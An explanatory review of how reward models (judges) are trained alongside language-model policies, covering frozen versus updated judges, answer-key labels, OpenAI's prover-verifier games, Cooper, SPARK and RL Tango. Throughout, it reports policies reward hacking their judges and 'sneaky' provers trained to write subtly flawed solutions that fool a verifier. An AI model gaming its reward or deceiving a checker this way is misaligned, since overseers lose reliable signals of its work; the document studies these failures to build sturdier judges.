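# What a judge trained alongside an AI model should learn from: ground truth, fresh human labels or game outcomes

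## What a judge is trained on, and why it is updated at all

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, get much of their final behaviour from reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, something scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. On many tasks no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, so developers use a second model to score the answers. This second model is the judge, which papers also call a reward model, a verifier or a critic.

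Some developers train the judge in the same run as the model. They need a source of correct verdicts for the judge to learn from. This could be known answers, human opinions, events in the world, the results of debates between models, or even its own earlier verdicts.

### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that learns by trial when to run the heater. It reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, receives a reward, and shifts toward whatever earned more. With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature reading, and a whole answer counts as one action with one score. The bigger difference is that the thermostat's reward is a fixed part of its surroundings, whereas in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward comes from a model that developers have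 trained to predict which answers people prefer.

In the classic recipe, developers first teach a model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons between pairs of its answers and train a judge on them, and finally optimise the model against that judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, used about 33,000 prompts to train the judge and 31,000 for the last step.

For a sense of what one round of that last step involves, take the set-up of Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts and the judge scores all 512. The algorithm then compares each score with the average for its prompt:

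A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_16) / 16

Here r_i is the judge's score for answer i, and A_i is that answer's "advantage". Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. In this case, the process repeats 200 times. Answer quality enters the formula only through r, so if the judge scores a bad answer above the others, the policy learns to give more answers like it.

In the classic recipe, the judge's weights are frozen while the policy trains against it. A co-trained judge is updated during the same process. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), for example, the policy writes critiques and a judge scores them. At every iteration, the judge first trains on the part of the data that has human labels, which adapts it to the critiques the policy is writing now, and then scores the rest.

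### What goes wrong with a frozen judge

One trouble is that the policy moves. A judge in the classic recipe has seen answers from the starting model only, and training exists to make the policy write something else. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this as an inequality. Write L_1(θ) for the average error of a judge with weights θ on the starting policy's answers, and L_i(θ) for its average error on the policy's answers after i updates. Ordinary training finds the weights θ° that make L_1 smallest. What the run needs at step i is θ*, the weights that make L_i smallest. By definition, then,

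L_i(θ°) ≥ L_i(θ*)

and the two sides are typically equal only at the start. More comparisons of the starting model's answers do not close the gap, however many there are. The argument does assume that no setting of the judge's weights reproduces human preferences exactly, since such a judge would be right everywhere. That seems a safe assumption.

The other problem arises even without drift, because a judge makes some mistakes from the first batch and training rewards the policy for answers that exploit them. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, tracks this problem. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic problems against frozen judges that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. In one pairing, the judge had 3 billion parameters and the policy had half a billion. The false positive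 rate rose from 27% at the start to an average of 86% between steps 101 and 150. On held-out problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% by step 150, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

Wang also ran the recipe with an answer key in place of the judge, which is the right control. The answer key raised the accuracy of a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy by about five points. The half-billion policy's gain was too small to tell from noise, so the judge doesn't explain why that policy failed to improve. The judge is still the likely reason it declined, because the same policy ended at 32% with the answer key.

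The accepted errors are ordinary. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy's solution works out each number correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters scored it 0.82 out of 1. Without any plan to deceive, the policy samples many answers, the judge accepts a few of the wrong ones, and the update makes those more common. When the policy raises its score this way without getting better at the task, it is called reward hacking.

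The symptoms are stranger on open-ended tasks. Baldo and colleagues trained one policy to write replies as a counsellor and another to write short stories, each against a frozen judge of human preferences. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The judges' scores rose throughout, but an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, and one for creative writing fell from 58.9 to 54.8. A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, which is partly why a judge that scores replies one at a time doesn't detect the problem.

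Instead of retraining the judge, which takes more work, developers can subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Most RLHF implementations do this. The penalty keeps the policy's answers closer to those the judge was trained on. It also limits how much the policy can learn, and as Lambert notes, a stronger penalty may just mean the policy takes more steps to reach the same place.

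### When a frozen judge holds up

Two recent results show that a frozen judge can work well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used a frozen judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The judge was first calibrated on about a thousand labelled answers, so that roughly 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. After 100 steps, the policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% in a matching run that used the answer key. The judge did worse on problems that the policy mostly failed, where it gave an average probability of 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were correct.

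Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a judge on some 560,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong. They then froze the judge and used it to supply the reward for about 300 further training steps. The policy did as well as one that kept receiving the program's marks. The researchers got this result with a version of the judge's score that they had corrected for length and converted to a yes or no. The uncorrected judge gave longer answers lower scores even when they were equally correct, and a policy rewarded with the raw score stopped reasoning.

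Both runs were short and in mathematics. One judge was about fifteen times the size of its policy. The other had just been trained on answers from nearly the same policy it then scored, so it had little time to become outdated. A frozen judge can probably work for a while if it is strong or recently trained, with trouble more likely on hard problems and in long runs. Those are also the cases where developers most want a judge, since easy problems with known answers don't need one.

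### The label

To update a judge, developers show it an answer together with a target verdict, the label, and adjust its weights to bring its own verdict closer. Let p be the judge's probability that the answer is correct, and let y be the label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the cross-entropy:

loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

With the same judge, answer and loss formula, the label y determines whether an update corrects the judge's mistake or reinforces it. Wang's judge was frozen and so was never updated, but its score of p = 0.82 for the answer with 31 pictures shows the difference. With the label 0, the loss is −log 0.18, about 1.71, and the update would lower the judge's score for this answer and others like it. With the label 1, the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20, and the update would raise the score further.

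Judges of human preference use a related formula in which the label records which of two answers a person chose. Here too, the loss measures how closely the judge agrees with the labels, not whether the labels are right.

Any scheme for co-training a judge should have an anchor, a source of labels that depends on the truth and not on the judge's own judgments. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that when the policy and judge adapt to each other without outside grounding, both can settle on the same shortcuts. Three questions help classify a training signal.

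- Does it depend on the truth? If the answer had been wrong, would the label have come out differently?
- Does it cover the answers the current policy gives, or only those of an earlier one?
- When does it arrive? The policy goes on training against the old judge until it does.

A signal can do well on one of these and badly on another. Li and colleagues had labels that depended on the truth and covered nearly the right answers, but they all arrived before the judge was frozen, so nothing could correct it afterwards. Ackermann and colleagues work on coverage. They write that fresh human comparisons of the current policy's answers would solve the problem but are slow and expensive to collect. They therefore reuse old comparisons, weighting each by the probability that the current policy would write those two answers, divided by the probability that the starting model would. This gives more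 weight to old labels on answers that still resemble the policy's output. Reweighting improved the final policy in their tests on summarisation and chat. It can't add human opinions on kinds of answers that nobody labelled, and its estimates get noisier as the policy's output becomes less like the starting model's.

Baldo and colleagues tried to repair their counselling judge by retraining it on the faults the policy had exploited. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 and started a new run. The benchmark score rose and then fell again while the judge's score kept climbing, and most of the faults were different from the earlier ones. This is limited evidence against updating judges, because the judge was updated only once and no psychologist looked at the new pairs. One language model had described the faults, another had spotted them in the answers, and an answer could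 be labelled "preferred" only if it was in the top quarter of the old judge's scores. The retrained judge was about as accurate on the test set as its predecessor (78.6% against 78.5%).

Repeated updates on better labels seem to help more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied judges retrained over several rounds on updated feedback, in a controlled benchmark. It found that overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, with smaller gains each time.

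### A hundred answers

A hypothetical example shows how much the source of the label matters. A policy writes 100 answers to one problem. Forty are correct, and 20 of the 60 wrong ones are persuasive. The judge accepts the 40 correct answers and the 20 persuasive wrong ones, so its false positive rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%.

We now update the judge on labels from three different sources. The first is an answer key that is always right. The second is human labellers, who are right about everything except the persuasive answers, half of which fool them. The third is the judge's own verdicts. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every verdict is yes or no, that the loss is the number of verdicts that differ from their labels, and that the judge learns its labels perfectly.

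| Source of the labels | Loss before the update | Errors corrected | Wrong answers still accepted | False positive rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Human labellers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17% |
| The judge's own verdicts | 0 | 0 | 20 | 33% |

The loss is zero in every row after the update, so someone who watched only the training curves could not tell the three judges apart. Before the update, they would have thought the worst source of labels was the best.

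If the policy gets a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one, and the advantage formula treats all 100 answers as one group, the average reward under the old judge is 0.6. A persuasive wrong answer then gets an advantage of +0.4, the same as a correct one. If the key takes three months to arrive, the policy learns from that +0.4 the whole time. Once the judge has learned from the key, the average drops to 0.4 and every persuasive wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.4.

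After the judge is updated on the human labels, the average is 0.5. The ten errors that people caught get −0.5 and the ten they missed get +0.5. The missed errors get more than before because the judge now rejects some of the answers they are compared with.

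## Answer keys: the verifier in OpenAI's prover-verifier games

In the example of the hundred answers, one update on the answer key removed all the judge's errors. In a real run, the policy keeps training and finds wrong answers that the corrected judge accepts, so the judge needs another correction. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) repeated this cycle for several rounds, using school arithmetic problems with known answers and a policy they trained to exploit the judge. They call the policy the prover and the judge the verifier.

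OpenAI's researchers mainly wanted solutions that people can check easily, which they called legibility, and they used the small verifier as a stand-in for a human reader. But their experiment is also the clearest case of a judge that learns from ground truth. A program compares each solution's final answer with the known one, which labels anything the prover writes immediately and at almost no cost. The label is correct for the final answer only, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct.

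### The game before language models

The idea goes back to Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, who worked with small neural networks. Their verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question and earns its reward by being right. The prover is more powerful, sends the verifier a message, and earns its reward whenever the verifier answers yes, whatever the truth. From the theory of interactive proofs they took two properties that a good verifier should have:

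- It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the true answer is yes.
- It is sound if no prover can convince it when the true answer is no.

The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can adapt to any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, it needs a rule that works whatever the prover does next. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this second game are exactly the complete and sound protocols, as long as the verifier picks its rule before seeing the particular problem.

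In one of their tests, each image contained a small plus sign, either red or blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover sent it a message indicating where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it. The verifier's precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, stayed at 1.0. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0 on the same test, because it had received no misleading messages in training and so had no incentive to learn to check them.

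### Helpful and sneaky

OpenAI used a single language model from the GPT-4 family as the prover, with a different prompt for each of two roles. In the helpful role, it had to write a clear and correct solution. In the sneaky role, it had to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer, without hinting at it. The verifier was a much smaller model from the same family. It was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute, according to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

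The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. Write V(x, z) for the score it gives to solution z of problem x. For a pair with correct solution z⁺ and wrong solution z⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ( V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻) ) + λ · V(x, z)²

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns a difference in scores into a probability, and λ is a small constant. If the verifier scores the wrong solution 2 and the correct one 1, the first term is −log σ(−1), or about 1.31. With the scores swapped it is 0.31. The second term, averaged over the solutions, keeps scores near zero. Without it, the verifier could add any constant to all its scores for a problem and the loss would not change. This is the formula that developers use for judges of human preference, except that here the answer key decides which solution is the better one.

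The prover's reward combines the verifier's score with the key. The model writes a batch of solutions in one role, and V′ is a solution's score minus the batch average. Then

- reward = −1 if V′ is zero or less
- reward = V′ if V′ is positive and the answer fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- reward = −V′ if V′ is positive and the answer does not fit the role

Here is how that works out for four made-up solutions with an average score of 0.5, assuming the same four appear in either role.

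| Final answer | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

The first row, a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly, is the case that makes ordinary training against a frozen judge fail. In the helpful role, this answer gets the heaviest penalty of the four, because the answer key overrides the verifier's score. In the sneaky role, it gets the highest reward, so the sneaky prover learns to produce the examples that are most useful for training the verifier.

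### One round

The researchers added about 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of school arithmetic problems and split the total in half. They trained the verifier on one half and the prover on the other.

In round 0, the verifier trains on solutions from the base prover, half of them correct and half wrong. The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover against it with reinforcement learning, typically for a few thousand steps. They replace some of the old solutions in the verifier's training data with solutions from the new prover, keeping the number per problem the same. Then they reset both models to their initial weights and start the next round.

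The verifier starts afresh each round, and only the data carries over. By round 4, its training mixture contains solutions from the base prover and from the prover of every earlier round, with an equal share for each earlier round and a balance of correct and wrong solutions within each. The new verifier therefore trains on all the known attacks together. A verifier trained only on the latest attacks might forget the old ones, and the prover could go back to them.

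The labels cover the current prover's answers reasonably well, but they reach the verifier late. Within a round the verifier is a frozen judge, and the prover has thousands of steps in which to exploit it. (Other researchers have updated the judge at every step.)

### What the theorem promises

Kirchner and colleagues adapt completeness and soundness to solutions, which the verifier scores from 0 to 1. Completeness means that for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and gets a 1. Soundness means that every wrong solution, from any prover of the same class, gets a 0. Their Theorem 1 states that the players are at a verifier-leading equilibrium if and only if completeness and soundness both hold. In such an equilibrium, the verifier picks its strategy knowing that the prover will respond as well as it can, and neither player can then gain by changing strategy.

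The main step of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium and the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above 0. The sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution, so the players are not at an equilibrium.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice. The theorem lets the prover be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, whereas language models sample their output at random and can represent only some functions. This difference may matter, because Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the matching guarantee for the 2021 game, which limits both players' strategies, no longer holds once those limits are relaxed. Training is also not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. In the theorem the verifier anticipates the prover's next move, but in training it learns from past attacks.

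The reward rule also breaks the theorem's assumption that any answer that fits the role earns more than any answer that doesn't. In the sneaky column of the table, the last solution is wrong, as the role requires, but it earns −1, while the second solution is correct and earns −0.5. The researchers also tried a rule that meets the requirement, but it worked worse.

So the theorem explains why the game is worth playing. Whether a trained verifier is sound has to come from attacking it.

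### Do the attacks get harder?

In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps before its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Since both roles share one set of weights, training for the helpful role might have weakened the sneaky one. The researchers therefore trained separate, purely sneaky provers against the frozen verifiers of five rounds, using three different reward rules. These attacks also took longer against later verifiers.

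Two of the three attacks still worked until round 4 against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Against a verifier with a hundredth, no attack after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. This is evidence that the verifier became harder to attack, but it falls well short of showing that the verifier is sound, since a longer run or a cleverer method might still have succeeded.

The wrong solutions also changed over the rounds. One from round 0 is for a problem about three exams that take three hours in total, where the first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice that. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts to get 33. One from round 3 works out how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gives the quotient as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three, but the rest of the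 reasoning follows correctly from that number. Each solution got a high score from the verifier from its own round.

The verifier could be too small or too large. Training went much the same way with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but it became unstable at one ten-thousandth. One prover trained against a verifier that small was asked for the age of a girl's father. It wrote paragraphs about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small model cannot check the work at all, and that a prover can too easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They could not rule out badly chosen training settings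 as the cause.

### When the prover sees only the score

The main experiment used the answer key both to train the verifier and to reward the prover, so we can't infer from its results what would happen where no key exists.

In one variant, which is closer to the usual situation, the prover had no role and its only reward was the verifier's score. The researchers trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, added solutions from the whole run to the verifier's data, labelled them with the answer key, and began again. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse with each round, though the trend partly reversed for one verifier size. Larger verifiers, up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps. Robustness against the sneaky attacks improved in only some rounds.

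Labels from an answer key can repair a judge even when the policy never sees the key, which is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone choosing a training signal. But this still requires a key, and the prover had to fail badly in each round to supply the examples. For tasks without a key, Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a verifier trained on many checkable subjects would carry over to others, but they had only one dataset and did not test this.

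### True labels, wrong lesson

A verifier can fit true labels without learning to check solutions. After round 0, most of the correct solutions in its data come from the helpful prover and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky prover. If the provers write in different styles, the verifier can predict the labels by recognising which prover wrote each solution. Anil and colleagues warned of this in 2021, comparing it to a poker player's "tell".

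To see whether this was happening, the OpenAI team trained a very small model to guess which prover had written a solution. Its score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was close to 1 by the end of the first round of prover training. In the last round it stayed near 0.5, so the stylistic clue had mostly disappeared. Under the alternative reward rule, the one that respects the theorem, the provers remained easy to tell apart throughout, and the attacks did not become steadily harder. The researchers think these two results are connected. Their preferred rule penalises any solution with a below-average score, which pushes both provers toward whatever style the verifier currently scores highly.

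Later work found two more ways that using true labels can fail. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o-mini as a verifier of Python programs, half of which contained a planted bug, with GPT-4o as the prover. They too retrained from scratch on data from all earlier rounds, but they kept only the exchanges in which the verifier had guessed right. In two of their set-ups, a verifier that seldom accepted programs became even more reluctant to accept them. The filter used true labels, but it removed the cases in which the verifier had wrongly rejected a good program. Replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true label reduced the number of test programs that the verifier got wrong on all ten attempts in every set-up. Average accuracy rose in some set-ups and fell in others.

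The other problem is that the opponent may be too weak. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to find errors in single steps of a mathematical solution, against a "sneaky generator" that turns correct steps into wrong ones. To label steps without human help, they had another model finish each solution several times. An altered step counted as wrong if the model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. After one round of the game, the critic scored 76.8% on a benchmark of steps that people had marked. The updated generator then beat the updated critic in only 13.2% of cases, and training on those games mixed with the earlier ones lowered the score to 72.0%. Using games between the same generator and the older critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time, raised the score to 77.7% instead. Chen and colleagues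 suggest overfitting as a possible cause of the drop. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that mixing in earlier games isn't enough if the new opponent is too weak.

### Forty-five seconds

OpenAI's team also tested whether people found it easier to check solutions that a small model could check. In the main study, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left almost 16,000 judgments.

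OpenAI's researchers compared the helpful prover with one rewarded only for correct answers. The second prover became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging heavily optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions as accurately as they judged the starting model's. However, the helpful prover's own accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the prover trained for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax".

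The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, which the paper's abstract presents as a main finding, but the figures come from an earlier pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Ten people took part, with a minute per solution, and they saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have improved their accuracy, so it can't explain the decline, but fatigue could. The finding that the score-only variant did not help human readers comes from the same pilot.

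### Separating the answer from the explanation

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026), Kim and Lee of the Korean university KAIST propose a way around the legibility tax. They first train a solver for correctness alone and freeze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's work so that the verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer, whether right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it argues for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

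The verifier again starts from its initial weights in each round and trains on a mixture of past opponents, but now each round counts twice as much as the one before, so the latest supplies about half of the data. Kim and Lee also correct the 2024 definition of completeness, which oddly required the prover to solve every problem. In their version, the verifier only has to accept the translator's solution when its answer is correct. They prove that the equilibria of the new game are the cases in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound in this sense.

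With a 7-billion-parameter solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on test problems. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's reproduction of the 2024 method. The 22.3% probably exaggerates how much accuracy the 2024 method loses. The reproduced prover had to write its final solution without working the problem out first, which Kim and Lee name as another possible main cause of its low accuracy.

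The decoupled game needs the answer key as much as the original did. The key is used to train the solver, label the verifier's data and identify the answer the sneaky translator must avoid. It also enters the faithful translator's reward, which is negative when the translator convincingly explains a wrong answer from the solver. Unlike in the original game, the verifier doesn't affect which answer the system gives.

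Nobody has yet tested the translations on people. The sample that Kim and Lee print is not entirely reassuring, because the wrong solution is easier to follow than the correct one. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver has to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without adding the two. The sneaky translation goes through the same two steps and answers 126.

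## Automatic checks at every step: Cooper's reward model

In OpenAI's game, the prover could train for thousands of steps before the verifier learned from any of its new solutions. Getting labels didn't require this delay, because a program can check a final answer as soon as the policy writes it. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used such checks in *Cooper* to update the judge at every training step.

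The program could have rewarded the policy directly, but Hong and colleagues wanted a judge because the program rejects too many correct answers. They tried Math-Verify, a popular open-source checker, on 1,098 answers to mathematics problems, half of them correct. It accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it rejected the other 204 correct answers, so its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, was only 63%. These false negatives mostly happen when an answer is in a format that the program can't parse, and a policy that depends on the program gets no reward for those answers.

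### One training step

Cooper's judge, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, so its task is closer to comparing two answers than to solving the problem. To train it, the researchers collected about 65,000 answers from 11 language models. Math-Verify and a language model, Qwen3-4B, each labelled them, and the researchers kept the 58,700 on which the two agreed. This filter removed correct answers that Math-Verify missed and Qwen3-4B recognized, so VerifyRM trained on few of the cases it was meant to handle. It still scored 89.4% on the benchmark those 1,098 answers come from, against 79.9% for Math-Verify.

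Each training step then goes as follows.

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem, and VerifyRM scores them.
2. For each problem, the training code picks at random one answer that Math-Verify accepts. This is the correct example.
3. A language model rewrites the correct example so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts it, the model tries again.
4. The policy updates on VerifyRM's scores.
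5. VerifyRM updates on the pairs of correct and wrong examples, with the same loss as OpenAI's verifier but without the term that keeps scores near zero.

In each step, the policy updates before VerifyRM does, so a wrong answer that VerifyRM scores as correct is still rewarded in that step.

Cooper never uses Math-Verify's rejections of the policy's own answers as labels, which keeps most of Math-Verify's false negatives out of the judge's training. A few could still get in at step 3, if the rewriting model changes an answer's format without making it wrong.

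The drawback is that VerifyRM never trains on the policy's real mistakes. OpenAI's researchers put great effort into collecting wrong solutions that their verifier rated highly, but Cooper doesn't use such solutions. Cooper may work anyway because a rewritten answer shares most of its text with the original. If the policy has found a phrase that raises VerifyRM's scores, the phrase will often appear in both answers in a pair, so VerifyRM can't use it to tell them apart. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

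### Results against a frozen judge and against rules

The researchers trained two small policies and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, frozen | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

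(These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. For the frozen judge with Qwen, the paper prints 38.9%, which doesn't match its own figures.)

With the frozen judge, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120, as its reward jumped to nearly 1. Updating the judge prevented this collapse, and the reward stayed around 0.5. But the gain over Math-Verify alone is only half a point for each policy, which is small for the extra work of training a second model, and another run might not reproduce it.

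VerifyRM's accuracy on the benchmark stayed close to 89.7% throughout, so the updates did not make it a better judge of answers in general. They presumably helped it judge the answers the policy was writing at the time, which a fixed benchmark doesn't contain.

### One model or two: SPARK and RL Tango

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model as both policy and judge. The program alone sets the policy's reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. SPARK then turns the checked attempts, which most runs discard, into exercises for the same model. The model has to decide whether an answer is correct, pick the better of two answers, or fix an answer that the program rejected. The judge's verdicts don't affect the policy's reward, so the policy gains nothing by fooling the judge. The verdicts are useful after training, when the model can check its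 own answer and try again.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. Its average score rose from 49.1 to 58.8 on reasoning benchmarks and from 42.0 to 54.1 on judging benchmarks. Training on the problems alone, without judging exercises, raised the judging score to 50.0, so about two-thirds of the improvement in judging came from getting better at the problems.

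*RL Tango* (2025) trains both the policy and the judge by reinforcement learning. The judge writes a critique that marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. If the verdict agrees with the program's check of the final answer, the judge receives a reward of 1, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nobody labels the individual steps. The policy's training signal combines the program's check with the judge's marks for each step. In the main set-up, the weight on those marks starts at 10% and shrinks to 0.1% to limit reward hacking. The judge receives 40 updates before the policy starts training, then one for every three policy updates.

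After 200 steps, the policy averaged 46.1% on five competition-level benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when it trained on the program's check alone. Some of these benchmarks are small, and on one of them a rise from 10% to 20% meant only three more correct answers out of 30. But the researchers found similar gains with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They also froze the judge in a toy task where the policy had to join the last letters of several words, and the policy ended up less accurate than one with no judge.

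### How a checker's errors become labels

Math-Verify's record in the Cooper experiment is not unusual. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) and found precision above 99% but an average recall of 86%. Recall fell as the models writing the answers became stronger. A checker may reject "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) traced most of the false negatives it studied to ordinary words in the answer or the key.

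Checkers often fail for more trivial reasons. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers. The strictest accepted 54% of them and the most lenient 95%. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures for one version of Math-Verify. Another checker tolerated errors of one part in ten thousand, so it wrongly accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000.

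Like the answer key in OpenAI's game, these programs pass a correct final answer even when the reasoning behind it is bad. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that such an answer is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning.

The same 1,098 answers can show how these errors enter the judge's labels. We assume that every Math-Verify verdict becomes a label, as would happen in SPARK, and, for illustration, that one in ten of the correct final answers follows from bad reasoning.

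| Label from the program | Answers | Wrong labels if only the final answer counts | Wrong labels if the reasoning must be valid too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 360 | 15 (4%) | 50 (14%) |
| Incorrect | 738 | 204 (28%) | 184 (25%) |

The first row includes about 35 lucky answers in addition to the 15 wrong ones that the program accepted. In the second row, the number falls because the program happened to reject about 20 lucky answers.

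A perfect judge of final answers would disagree with 219 of these labels, or 20%. When the judge accepts a correct answer that the program missed, the label 0 trains it to give correct answers in that format a lower score. Cooper avoids most of this problem by taking its correct examples from the first row and making its own wrong ones, but it has no protection against the lucky answers.

Research on policies that train on faulty checks suggests that the damage may be limited. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a simple quantity,

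J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

and predicts that errors mainly slow learning down as long as J is positive. For Math-Verify on these answers, J is 1 − 0.03 − 0.37, or 0.60. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports runs on programming tasks in which raising the false negative rate from 5% to 40%, with false positives at 5%, barely changed the policy's best score (0.892 against 0.891, from a single random seed).

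These results are less reassuring for a judge because they come from errors that the researchers added at random. A real checker's errors follow patterns, which a judge trained on its labels can learn. If the program always rejects an unusual notation, the judge will learn to reject it too. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a policy's accuracy was 85.6% with a sound checker but 0.6% with one that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python".

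### Right verdicts without any checking

Even with perfect labels, a judge rewarded for the right verdict can do well without checking anything. With only two possible verdicts, random guessing is right half the time, and always giving the more common verdict does better if the answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. RL Tango's judge quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time because the policy got most problems wrong early on.

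The researchers responded by giving each answer a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers of its kind, correct or wrong. If 90 of 100 answers are wrong, the 10 correct ones then carry 25% of the total weight instead of 10%. This reduces the incentive to reject everything but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't stop a judge from using surface patterns, such as the differences in style that could reveal OpenAI's sneaky prover.

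Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, found the opposite bias. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solves a problem and writes a short critique after each step, with a score of 1 or 0. After training on examples written by GPT-5, it marked only 4% of final answers as wrong, when 27% were. They then rewarded the model when its last critique agreed with the answer key, and applied this reward only to the critiques so that it wouldn't also reinforce the reasoning. The model caught 42.6% of wrong answers, compared with 21.2% after the same training without this reward, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 95.7% to 89.8%.

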